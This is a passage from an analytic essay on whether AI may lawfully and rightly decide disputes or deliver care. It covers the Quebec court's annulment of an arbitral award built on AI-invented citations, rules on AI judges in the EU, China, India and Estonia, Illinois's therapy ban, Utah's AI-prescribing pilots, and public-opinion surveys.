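He supported his legal reasoning with one article and four decisions, none of which existed. Three of the decisions had the reference numbers of unrelated cases. He cited the fourth to show that a tribunal had accepted a 30-day limit set by contract, but the real case with a similar number concerned a limit in Quebec's Labour Code.

Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026 in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). He could not annul it just for being wrong, because Quebec courts may not review the merits of an award, even for errors of law. He also rejected an argument that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar rule, which gave a building contractor 120 days to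 give notice of a claim, so a real precedent supported much the same result as the invented ones.

Sheehan annulled the award because Jeanniot had not followed the procedure the parties had agreed on. By choosing an arbitrator, the parties gained the right to that arbitrator's own decision. Sheehan added that people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it, that arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, and that the public must be able to trust arbitration. A perfect AI would remove the concern about first impressions, since it would have no mistakes to discover, but the parties would still not get a decision by the arbitrator they had chosen.

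Sheehan also relied on an old legal rule that someone given a power to decide may not pass it on without authorisation. He quoted guidelines from the Canadian Judicial Council under which judges may not delegate their decisions to an assistant or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities". That phrase makes the rule one of principle. The rule applies equally to human assistants and programs, so delegating to a program with a mind would still require authorisation. Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use clerks and research assistants and consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for writing the decision.

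### Why the court annulled the award

Commentators disagree about what went wrong. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2026) thinks the case rests on the parties' right to a decision by the arbitrator they selected. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) also emphasises that Jeanniot had delegated part of his power to decide. Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* instead attributes the annulment to his reliance on authorities that did not exist, and the law firm Gowling WLG takes a similar view.

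The judgment itself supports the first reading. Sheehan annulled the award because he concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and abandoned his role of reviewing the result. He inferred this from the fact that every authority Jeanniot relied on was fictitious. A Quebec court must also consider how serious a breach was and how far it affected the award, and the false citations mattered here too. Jeanniot's reasoning depended on them, so Sheehan thought that checking them might have changed Jeanniot's mind.

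False citations in an award may not mean that the arbitrator delegated the decision. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, Jeanniot told a trade publication that he had decided the case and drafted the award himself, and had then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If so, he delegated the search for supporting authorities, not the decision. The parties could still complain that he had carelessly presented reasons no court had ever endorsed as settled law, but the person responsible for deciding their case would still have decided it.

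An arbitrator's duty not to delegate the decision applies however well the AI performs, but the AI's performance may greatly affect what a court does about a breach. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* argues that if Jeanniot had verified the authorities, his use of AI would not in itself have justified annulment. That is plausible if he had also made the decision. Sheehan allowed that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a minor issue, but he did not say that an arbitrator could leave the whole decision to AI so long as the citations were real. An arbitrator who did that would break the rule against delegation even if the award were flawless. The losing party might still fail to overturn the award, because it would struggle to show that the breach had affected the result.

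### LaPaglia's claim against Valve

The Californian case shows how hard it is to prove that an arbitrator has delegated a decision. A consumer named LaPaglia asked a federal court to set aside an arbitrator's award in his dispute with the video game company Valve. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence*, a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces his argument. His lawyers said the arbitrator had included facts neither side had raised, some of them false, such as the claim that the children's game Roblox had horror elements. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox passage, and it replied that the awkward and repetitive phrasing suggested AI.

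This is weak evidence. People also write awkwardly, and arbitrators who know an industry may add details they half remember. Valve replied that the clerk's question was LaPaglia's only evidence, and that it concerned one paragraph of a 27-page award. It also pointed out that LaPaglia's lawyers had attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it. The blog traced the quotation to a later annotation, reproduced on a legal AI company's website.

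LaPaglia's legal argument was better. His agreement with Valve provided for "a neutral arbitrator" who would give written reasons, and he argued that both sides had expected a human. He compared the AI to an impostor who had sat on an arbitration panel without the necessary qualifications. An American appeal court had set aside that panel's award because nobody could tell whether the impostor had influenced the outcome. On that approach, a court might set aside even a flawless award, because it would not need proof that the outsider had changed the result.

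The court never ruled on this argument. It dismissed the case in December 2025 because the amount in dispute did not exceed the $75,000 threshold for federal jurisdiction. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) quotes David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, who doubts that an invented citation alone would overturn an American award. Federal law lets courts intervene only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the parties granted.

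Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when there are no obvious mistakes. In both disputes, suspicion began with mistakes. As AI makes fewer mistakes, arbitrators will be able to delegate their decisions to it with less risk of being caught, even though the rule against doing so stays the same.

### A flawless award written in secret

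Suppose Jeanniot had let AI decide the case, and it had dismissed the claim in a perfect award that cited only real precedents. Osman could still have said that Jeanniot had broken a promise, because he had agreed to decide the dispute and would have put his name to a decision that was not his. A couple who hire a particular wedding photographer have the same sort of complaint if he sends somebody else, even if the pictures are superb.

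He would also have wronged the health authority, even though it won, because he had made it the same promise. Annulling the award would make the authority go through a second arbitration because of something the arbitrator did, so courts have good reason to consider how serious a breach was before they annul an award. A court could leave a flawless award in place and still make the arbitrator return his fee.

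This complaint passes both tests, since neither perfect work nor a conscious machine would make the award Jeanniot's own. But it would be just as strong if he had secretly asked another arbitrator to decide, so it is no reason to think AI should not judge. The complaint also depends on what the parties expect. If everyone in an industry came to assume that arbitrators let AI write their awards, an arbitrator who did so without mentioning it might no longer be deceiving anyone. To be safe, an arbitrator could ask the parties.

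### Does the person who signs the award decide the case?

The American Arbitration Association does ask, but it promises that a human arbitrator will make the final decision, and it advertises "100% Human Judgment" on its web page. If the arbitrator signs whatever the AI drafts, the parties have not received what they agreed to. Gowling WLG asks how much discretion the arbitrator really has over the draft. The parties never see the draft, so they cannot tell what the arbitrator changed.

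Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, argues that this mixture of human and machine is more dangerous to human judging than full automation. An AI summary of a case puts some facts first and leaves some arguments at the edges, and the arbitrator will find it hard to see the dispute any other way. As arbitrators come to rely on plausible drafts, they go from writing decisions to editing them, and then to publishing somebody else's work. The association asks parties to check the summaries, but Meliniotis points out that opponents seldom agree that a short summary is fair, and he expects pressure for speed to weaken the check. He would let AI correct arithmetic and spelling, and perhaps help to express a conclusion the arbitrator had already reached, but not summarise the arguments, identify the issues or weigh the evidence.

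That would rule out much of what clerks now do for judges. A clerk who summarises a long file also chooses what the judge notices first, and we don't usually conclude that the clerk decided the case. Meliniotis could answer that clerks differ, while one program might frame every construction dispute in the country the same way. This is a good reason to use several programs or to make the arbitrator read the original documents. But an arbitrator who has read them can agree with the draft and still exercise judgement, just as a judge can with a draft sentence.

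The association could test whether arbitrators do this. It could give a group of arbitrators an old case, with a draft award for the builder going to half of them and an equally well-written draft for the customer going to the other half. If most of them signed the draft they received, the AI would in effect be deciding, but if most reached the same result regardless of the draft, their review would amount to judgement. The association could publish the results so that parties knew what they were agreeing to.

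The arbitrator's review also matters for accuracy. Horton notes that American courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, so the awards used to train the AI may contain legal errors that no appeal court could correct. The AI could learn these errors, and the arbitrator who signs may be the last person able to catch them. A perfect AI would make this check unnecessary for accuracy, but if the arbitrator signed without thinking, the parties would still not have had the human decision they were promised.

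### Two companies that agree to have no human at all

A builder and a customer could avoid the problem by agreeing that an AI alone will decide, with nobody to review it. If they both know what they are choosing and the award is flawless, nobody has deceived them or broken a promise to them. Meliniotis attributes the functionalist view to Horst Eidenmüller and Faidon Varesis (2020). Functionalists ask why the law should care whether a person or a machine decides if the machine's output is as good as a competent tribunal's. Like Volokh, they judge the decision by its quality. They can still condemn Jeanniot, since people have good reason to want arbitrators to keep their promises.

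Some parties might want a machine that imitates past arbitrators, even if, as Ebrahimi Afrouzi would say, it only predicts what a human would decide. Two companies with a half-finished building may be content with a reliable prediction of what a typical construction arbitrator would say, provided it arrives soon enough for them to get back to work.

Meliniotis thinks English courts should refuse to enforce the machine's decision even so. He argues that two conditions of adjudication are so basic that parties cannot waive them. A human being must be responsible for the decision as its author, and the courts must be able to supervise the process. His objection is one of principle, because he says a machine could become cleverer, more accurate and more consistent than any human tribunal and still not meet them.

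He considers three ways in which the winning company might ask for enforcement:

- It could call the decision an arbitral award. But England's Arbitration Act 1996 makes an arbitrator's authority personal, and a machine is not a person.
- It could call it an expert determination, in which the parties agree to accept, for example, an accountancy firm's valuation of some shares. The rules are looser here, because the expert can be a firm and need not follow the procedures of a fair hearing unless the contract requires it. Meliniotis replies that the experts in every reported case have been human professionals, whether or not they worked through a firm.
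- It could simply say that the two sides had a contract to pay whatever the machine decided, much as borrowers agree to pay interest that follows the Bank of England's base rate. Meliniotis considers this the strongest argument. He answers that the base rate is a fact that anybody can look up, while the machine would be deciding who was right.

The last answer is not wholly convincing. Two neighbours who disagree about which of them owes the other £200 might agree to toss a coin. Most people would think the loser ought to pay, although a coin takes no responsibility and hears no arguments. Meliniotis could reply that nobody mistakes a coin toss for justice, because it isn't meant to settle who was right. But the two companies could also describe their machine's decision as just an agreed way of ending the dispute, and leave open whether it was a judgement at all.

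Meliniotis would enforce an agreement that the companies made after seeing the machine's answer, since they would then have settled the dispute themselves. He opposes a promise, made before anyone knows the answer, to accept it. But parties go to arbitration to bind each other in advance, because a company that can wait for the answer will accept it only if it likes the result.

Meliniotis's demand for a responsible author is also weaker than it sounds. English law already lets parties agree that an arbitrator need not give reasons, and arbitrators are rarely liable in damages for their decisions. The loser may therefore receive an unexplained award from someone it cannot sue. Meliniotis replies that responsibility differs from legal liability, and that an arbitrator who signs an award undertakes to answer for it professionally. This undertaking has some value because other parties can stop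 hiring an arbitrator who decides badly. They could also stop using a bad program, though they could not blame it.

Meliniotis concludes that the tribunal must be human, but under the second test his argument supports a narrower conclusion. He objects that a machine does not believe its own reasons, has no conception of justice and cannot understand itself as bound by law. A machine with a mind might have none of these limitations, and could then be a responsible author. He needs another argument to show that the tribunal must be human, as Lord Sumption did.

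When two well-informed companies get a flawless decision from a machine they chose, the public might be wronged even though the companies are not, because the public's courts would be using force to carry out a decision that nobody is accountable for. English courts already come close to this. When a defendant in an online money claim admits a debt and asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a judge looks at the order only if a party asks. Meliniotis might reply that the cases differ because the parties to a money claim can ask for a judge. The companies could also give each side a right to human review, though many companies would be paying for the machine to avoid one.

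American law might be more permissive. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms. She still questions whether courts would enforce an award that no human had signed, and some legislatures allow only people to be arbitrators.

### When one side writes the contract

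Consent means less when one side has no real choice. According to Quinn Emanuel, parties can agree to use the association's AI arbitrator in advance or after a dispute arises. Bloomberg reports that the association expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment cases. An employer could put the agreement into a contract that a new employee signs on the first day. The employee would have consented on paper, perhaps without knowing about the clause, and could lose the job by refusing. Legal scholars told Bloomberg that lawyers for workers already see employment arbitration as tilted towards employers.

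This is a fault in the agreement, and appointing a human arbitrator under the same clause would not fix it. But it means the employee's signature can't show that they accepted a machine's judgement. The association could ask the employee again once there was a dispute, when both sides knew what they might lose, and hold an ordinary arbitration if the employee refused.

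## Laws on AI judges, therapists and prescribers

The Quebec court applied an old rule against delegation to an arbitrator's secret use of AI. Lawmakers elsewhere have been writing rules specifically for AI. The European Union, China and India all want humans to decide court cases, Illinois has banned AI therapy, and Utah lets an AI prescribe acne treatments while doctors check less and less of its work. None of these texts mentions whether a machine could be conscious, understand a case or act for moral reasons. Those ideas come up only in speeches by officials who defend the rules. The texts also seldom make clear whether a ban would still apply to a machine that did the job perfectly, so we have to infer this from the reasons lawmakers give and from how they expect the rules to change.

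### The European Union's rules for courts

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and attaches duties to others that it classes as high-risk. It does not ban AI judges. Under *Recital 61* (2024), in the Act's preamble, AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU law but create no duties of their own.

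The binding rules are about AI that helps judges. The Act's list of high-risk uses (European Union, 2024) covers systems that help a court research the facts and the law or apply the law to a particular case. Purely administrative software, such as a program that removes names from published judgments, is exempt. According to the European Commission's help desk for the Act, a system that finds similar cases, looks for patterns in their reasoning and drafts text for the judgment is high-risk as a whole, even if one of its parts might be exempt on its own. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system and disregard its output. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

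Recital 61 gives bias, error and opacity as the reasons for treating these systems as high-risk. These are objections to performance, since a perfect AI would have none of these faults. The sentence about final decisions is worded as a principle, but the recital gives no reason for it. The legislators may have thought that no machine could have authority over a litigant, or they may only have doubted in 2024 that any machine was good enough.

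An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers far more than courts. Adopted in 2016, it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. Exceptions apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Article 22 therefore wouldn't stop a government from passing a law that let machines decide small claims, as long as the law included such safeguards.

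When the European Commission proposed the forerunner of this rule in 1992, it warned that people might attach too much importance to a computer's apparently objective result and abdicate their own responsibilities. Trusting a computer too much does harm only if the computer is sometimes wrong, but an official can abdicate responsibility even to a computer that is always right. The concern about responsibility therefore passes the first test, and it passes the second because the duty belongs to the official, whatever the computer's mind is like.

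The word "solely" raises the same question as the case of an arbitrator who signs whatever the AI drafts, which is whether the decision is still automated. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a person's credit score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a judge's signature might not make a judgment human if the judge nearly always signed what the AI drafted.

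### What Estonian and Chinese courts automate

In March 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was designing a robot judge. Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* repeated that the system would decide claims of less than €7,000 and that the loser could appeal to a human. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the *Wired* article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project or ambition.

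Estonia does automate the payment order, a quick procedure for undisputed debts. In 2022 about half of all civil cases went to the department that handles it, and the ministry thought the procedure could one day be fully automated. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, an algorithm prepares the order for claims of up to €8,000 from what the parties submit, and the creditor can enforce it like a judgment. Court staff still check that the court has jurisdiction and that the debtor has received the papers. The official description of the procedure does not expressly tell the parties that the first decision is semi-automatic. A debtor who disputes the claim can object, and the case can then go through ordinary proceedings.

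In its denial, the ministry said it was looking for ways to make the courts' workload bearable, and it did not rule out using AI to assist judges. It did not argue that machines ought not to judge. Chief Justice Villu Kõve had gone further in 2020, saying that AI might settle some standard matters from start to finish if they involved no discretion and humans handled disputes and appeals. An article in the Supreme Court of Estonia's yearbook assumes that courts will use AI and discusses how much and when.

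In Estonia, the obstacle to AI judges is constitutional. *Robot judge*, the law firm Ellex's summary of an article by Karl Joonas Kendla, describes a "monopoly of justice" that reserves judicial decisions for human judges, partly to guard against external influence. That purpose would justify excluding an AI controlled by a private company, even a perfect and conscious one, but not an AI that the courts built and ran themselves.

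Press reports have also made China's courts sound more automated than official policy allows. In 2019 Agence France-Presse described a virtual judge in Hangzhou, an avatar that asked the parties questions online, but human judges watched the proceedings and made the important rulings. Much of the automation in Chinese courts is office work, such as transcribing hearings and finding similar cases. Software also alerts judges when a sentence is inconsistent with earlier ones, and some systems, such as the Phoenix platform, draft judgments in routine disputes.

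China's Supreme People's Court set out the official policy in a December 2022 opinion, which bars AI from deciding cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. The ban is therefore one of principle and does not depend on how well AI performs. Judges may use AI's results only as a reference, remain responsible for their decisions, and may decline its help.

The court offers little argument for the rule beyond keeping judges responsible. Litigants may deserve a judge who answers to them, but a government may also want someone it can discipline. Earlier in 2022, the *South China Morning Post* had reported that judges who rejected the AI's recommendation had to explain why in writing. If so, Chinese judges can disagree with the AI, but this requirement gives them a reason not to.

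### India's draft ban on AI decisions

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) came out for public comment on 3 June 2026. A report in the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still called them a draft in late November.

The drafters favour using AI for almost everything except the decision itself. Courts would have to look for ways to use it, and anyone who refused to permit a tool would have to record their reasons and restrict it no more than the concern required. The Chief Justice could relax most of the rules, but nobody could relax the prohibitions, which the drafters call absolute. Courts could not reach a judgment or a finding of fact through AI alone, or let AI pass sentence without a human in the loop. They also could not use AI to score anyone's risk of fleeing or reoffending, or to assess a witness's credibility.

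rawveg (2026), in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*, a blog post, concludes that the draft forbids AI from touching the act of deciding. This goes too far. Judges could treat an AI's view of a verdict or sentence as advice, provided they evaluated it independently, and one committee would have the job of developing tools to assist adjudication. Another clause lets the responsible officer skip checking an AI's output after recording a reason in writing. That fits badly with independent evaluation, and a judge with thousands of cases waiting would not have to look far for a reason.

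The drafters list "human primacy" as a principle but do not explain it. Their ban on unexplainable AI addresses an obvious concern about appeals, which an AI that explained itself well would resolve. They identify no comparable concern behind the ban on AI decisions. They call that ban absolute, which suggests that better performance would not lift it, although they also provide for reviews of the rules when AI changes significantly.

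The ban on risk scores is similar. Under the draft, judges who decide on bail would still have to predict whether someone will flee, but without a score. That may be sensible given the mixed record of the American tools, though the ban would also apply to a tool that was never wrong.

Chief Justice Surya Kant has given reasons in his speeches. The New Indian Express's *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience* (2026) reports that he said the words of its headline in August, at a meeting with a German judge. This reason depends on the machine's mind, since an AI that was a moral agent would presumably have something like a conscience. Two months earlier, according to The Pioneer's *Justice must remain a human endeavour* (2026), he had said in Moscow that administering justice must remain "fundamentally a human endeavour". No machine could meet that condition, even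 if it had a conscience. Like Lord Sumption, he would have to say which of the two reasons he means.

### Illinois bans AI therapy and Utah tests AI prescribing

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as billing, scheduling and keeping notes, but not to make treatment decisions, detect clients' emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering reassurance or empathy. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials are exempt.

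The legislators' stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". This is a concern about performance, and it would not apply to an AI that was regulated and qualified. But the Act gives an AI no way to qualify, however well it performs, because only an individual can hold a licence. The ban on detecting emotions also applies however accurate the program is.

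Some legislators may have thought, as Weizenbaum did, that a therapist has to be a person. Others may only have distrusted the chatbots of 2025 and wanted a rule that was easy to enforce. A minimum driving age, for example, bars even fifteen-year-olds who drive well, and nobody takes it to mean that driving at fifteen is wrong in principle. The wording of a flat ban doesn't show which view its supporters held.

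Illinois lawmakers may also have wanted to protect jobs. *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (The National Law Review, 2025) quotes an official description that lists protecting the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers among the law's aims. A perfect AI would threaten those jobs even more, whether or not it had a mind, so this reason passes both tests. But it concerns a wrong to therapists, and gives patients no reason to object to an AI.

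A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would exempt clinical research at academic medical centres until 2030 and require a report on how safe and effective the AI was. Its sponsors evidently think evidence matters. But researchers could use AI only alongside licensed professionals, so they would struggle to show how well it works without them.

Utah's AI office can waive particular rules for a company for 12 months to gather evidence before the state changes the law permanently. Since January 2026, an AI made by Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions under one such agreement. In October, Nolla Health began using AI to issue new prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients,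 reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state does not endorse the technology, and patients who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under the laws it has not waived.

The reasoning behind the stages is clearest in a dispute over Doctronic. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending that trial. Officials refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the AI would have to prove safe at each stage before moving to the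 next. They thus treated the barrier as technical. Volokh would similarly promote a program from drafting opinions to deciding cases. This approach would not reassure anyone who thinks that a patient is owed a doctor's decision, because on that view the last stage is wrong even if the AI never makes a mistake.

Utah officials have not been entirely consistent about whether AI should replace human judgement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* quotes the principle of "doctor, not device", under which automation only supports that judgement. Yet in the partnership's last stage, the AI would renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, and doctors would review only a random sample.

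Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In 97% of cases, the first or a second physician thought renewal appropriate. But the physicians relied on information the AI had gathered, so both could have missed a side effect it had failed to ask about.

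Small trials also can't rule out rare harms. If none of Nolla's first 100 patients had a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, it could still be 0.6%. That risk may be acceptable for acne cream, but the state would want far more evidence before doctors reduced their oversight of prescriptions for a drug that can kill.

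A court could copy Utah's stages, but it would have more trouble knowing when to move to the next one. Doctors can usually see whether a rash has cleared up, but when a judge and an AI disagree about what "reasonable" means in a statute, no later event will show which was right.

### Does the European Convention guarantee a human judge?

A right to a human judge might already exist in human rights law. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. It covers criminal charges and disputes over civil rights and obligations. The drafters did not specify in 1950 that the tribunal must be human, presumably because they never imagined any other kind. The European Court of Human Rights does not appear to have ruled on an AI judge, so the argument for the right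 has to rely on the court's decisions about tribunals in general.

The best support is *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), in which a minister had not followed the proper procedure when choosing judges for a new appeal court. The European Court of Human Rights held that the very notion of a tribunal requires judges selected on merit, meaning both technical competence and moral integrity. A lawyer could argue that a program has no moral integrity, so a court consisting of a program is not a tribunal. The lawyer could also argue that Article 6 requires a tribunal to consider the parties' arguments properly, which seems to imply that somebody is there to consider them.

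Technical competence is a matter of performance, and moral integrity could be too, if it means only reliably refusing bribes and following the law. If it means acting well for moral reasons, an AI might perform perfectly and still lack it, unless it was a moral agent. To exclude an AI that was a moral agent as well, the lawyer would have to read "judges" as "human judges". The Icelandic case gives little support for this reading, because it concerned only which humans the minister should have appointed.

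Even if Article 6 guarantees a human judge, it would still allow AI to make many decisions. The court lets administrative officials make the first decision on minor offences, such as traffic violations, provided the accused can then take the case to a proper court. It also lets people waive some of their rights under Article 6, as companies do when they agree to arbitration. A scheme in which AI decided parking fines and a human judge heard any appeal would probably comply.

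Article 6 can also count against refusing AI. The court has repeatedly found that states, especially Italy, violated the right to a hearing within a reasonable time. A country that kept its human judges only by making people wait ten years would breach the same article it relied on to exclude machines.

### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that there should be any such general right. In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), he observes that European law had adopted the idea in the GDPR without anyone defining the right precisely or justifying it clearly. He examines four possible justifications and rejects each as a basis for a general right:

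- Human decisions might be more accurate across the population. A better machine would remove this reason, and in some tasks machines already do better.
- People have an interest in taking part in decisions about them and hearing the reasons. But a procedure that uses a machine can let people submit evidence and challenge the result, and human officials do not always explain themselves.
- A machine might not reason enough, or might treat people as members of a group. Human officials also generalise from people they have dealt with before.
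- Machine decisions might harm people other than the person concerned, for instance by entrenching racial inequality. Human decisions can do that too, and a right to a human decision-maker wouldn't prevent it.

Huq concludes that the proper limits on machine decisions are technical, and he proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. He intends the right to address due process, privacy and discrimination as well. His position is close to Utah's, since both focus on what a machine must get right before we rely on it.

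This is a strong answer to rules like Article 22, which cover decisions as varied as loans and welfare, but it is less decisive about judges. Huq writes mainly about tools that predict, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will return to court, and we can check those predictions against what the defendant does. A ruling on what a statute means doesn't predict anything, so it is unclear how anyone would calibrate an AI that made such rulings. Susienka's complaint that nobody bears the moral weight of a sentence also doesn't fit easily under any of Huq's four headings. Huq rejects only a general right to a human decision, so someone could accept his whole argument and still want a human to pass life sentences.

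### India's backlog and the people who get no judgement

More than 56 million cases were pending in India when the Supreme Court published its draft, according to rawveg, and people there can wait years or decades for a hearing. The India Justice Report of 2025 counted about 21,000 judges, which works out to more than 2,600 pending cases per judge. India's National Crime Records Bureau counted more than 430,000 prisoners awaiting trial at the end of 2022, about three-quarters of everyone in prison.

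Many people whose cases an AI judge could decide would otherwise get no decision for years, but most objections to AI judges compare a machine's decision with a human one. A woman who has waited fifteen years to learn whether she owns her family's land has not had a judge who understands her, answers to her or could change places with her. In that time a witness who could have helped her may have died, and she may have settled for much less than she was owed. A ban on AI therapy likewise harms patients most where mental health providers are scarce, and the Utah Department of Commerce notes that most of the state's counties have too few.

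People usually reply that the state should hire more judges. India's Law Commission recommended 50 judges per million people in 1987, and the country now has about 15. Hiring more would still be the better remedy, because it would reduce the backlog without wronging anyone, but people have been waiting for it for nearly forty years. A government could also use AI judges as an excuse never to do it. Rich litigants would then take their disputes to private human arbitrators, while AI would decide poorer litigants' cases.

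It is also uncertain how much an AI judge would reduce delay. Absent witnesses, repeated adjournments and papers that never reach the other side hold up cases, and the drafters would let courts use AI for scheduling and preparing notices. Only delay caused by a shortage of judges can count against the ban. Appeals would take up some of the time saved. If AI decided ten million simple cases and one loser in five appealed to a human, judges would still have two million cases to hear, but the other eight million would be resolved.

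Courts could shorten some of the worst delays without letting AI judge anything. Under a law in force since July 2024, Indian courts must generally release prisoners on bail once they have been held awaiting trial for half the maximum sentence, or a third for a first offence. The rule excludes crimes punishable by death or life imprisonment. Software could search prison records for people who have passed the threshold and alert a judge. This is mostly arithmetic and doesn't require predicting what a prisoner will do.

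The land dispute is harder, because somebody has to decide who is right. The drafters could let both parties agree to an AI judge after, say, five years of waiting, with an appeal to a human judge. This would treat the right to a human decision as one its holder can give up. But whoever is living on the land benefits from delay and would probably refuse. If the woman could choose the AI by herself, her opponent would lose the right to a human decision at first instance, though not on appeal. That seems a smaller loss than another decade without a ruling. The draft rules out both versions, even for a perfect AI. She could fairly ask what concern the ban addresses in her case, since the drafters require an answer to that question before a court refuses any other use of AI.

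## What the public objects to: surveys and robot-court experiments

Lawmakers seldom explain why they want a human to decide court cases. Researchers have studied ordinary people's objections by asking about them directly, or by describing an imaginary court and changing one feature at a time. Nearly all their evidence consists of Americans' answers to online questions. Much of the opposition comes from doubts about how well AI performs, but some of it remains when researchers tell people to assume the AI is better than a human.

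### The jobs Americans would keep for humans

Simon Friis and James Riley used the perfect-AI test in a survey that collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations, ten from each participant. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI, and 58% with an AI that outperformed people at lower cost. Better performance and lower cost were therefore enough to gain public support for automating more than a quarter of the occupations.

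Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits, on a scale from 1 to 7. About 12% of occupations stayed off-limits for this reason. The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reproduces some of the scores. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, marriage and family therapists 5.64, and administrative law judges and similar officials 5.62, while file clerks scored 2.17. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) adds funeral directors and artists to the off-limits group and lists sports medicine physicians among the jobs people were merely reluctant to hand over.

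Judging and therapy are among the jobs that Americans most want humans to keep doing, but the work of at least one kind of doctor is not. People might feel even more strongly about criminal courts, because administrative law judges decide disputes with government agencies, for example over disability benefits, and do not send people to prison.

The scores are rough because each occupation received only about 25 ratings. If individual answers typically lay 1.5 points from the average, the average could be off by about 0.6 points in either direction. We therefore can't tell whether people mind an AI judge more or less than an AI priest, but the gap between a judge and a file clerk is far too large to be chance.

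A high score also doesn't show that people think the AI would wrong anyone. Athletes scored 5.52, almost the same as judges, yet a robot sprinter would wrong nobody. It would only defeat the purpose of a race, which is to see what human bodies can do. Some participants may have thought an AI judge would likewise defeat the purpose of a trial, while others may have thought it would mistreat the defendant.

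It is also unclear what participants took "outperform" to mean. Someone who thinks small children need love from their carers might conclude that an AI childminder could never outperform a person, and so reject it for its performance. Participants who believe that judging requires empathy could have reasoned the same way. Because the two descriptions differed only in the AI's performance and cost, the ratings can't show whether people would have been happier with a conscious AI.

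People were much more willing to let AI assist human workers. Support was 94% with today's AI and nearly 96% with the better one. Friis and Riley also found that the occupations the public protects tend to pay more and to employ more White people and more women. They warn that resistance to AI could therefore worsen economic and racial inequality, even if people resist only out of concern for dignity and care.

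### Opponents who say that proof would not move them

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, suggests that opposition is more stubborn. They analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that the headlines treated AI as a moral issue at least as much as they did vaccines or genetically modified organisms. They also surveyed representative samples of Americans about AI art, chatbots, romantic companions and legal tools. According to their summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), most opponents said their views would not change even if AI proved safe and beneficial. According to an early abstract, most opponents of legal AI, AI art and AI companions disregarded the technology's risks and benefits.

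These results are compatible with Friis and Riley's because that study counted occupations, while Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues counted opponents. The public as a whole can come to support automating a job while a minority still objects. Michael Inzlicht, the psychologist who supervises Oldemburgo de Mello's doctorate, stresses that the people who moralise AI are a minority.

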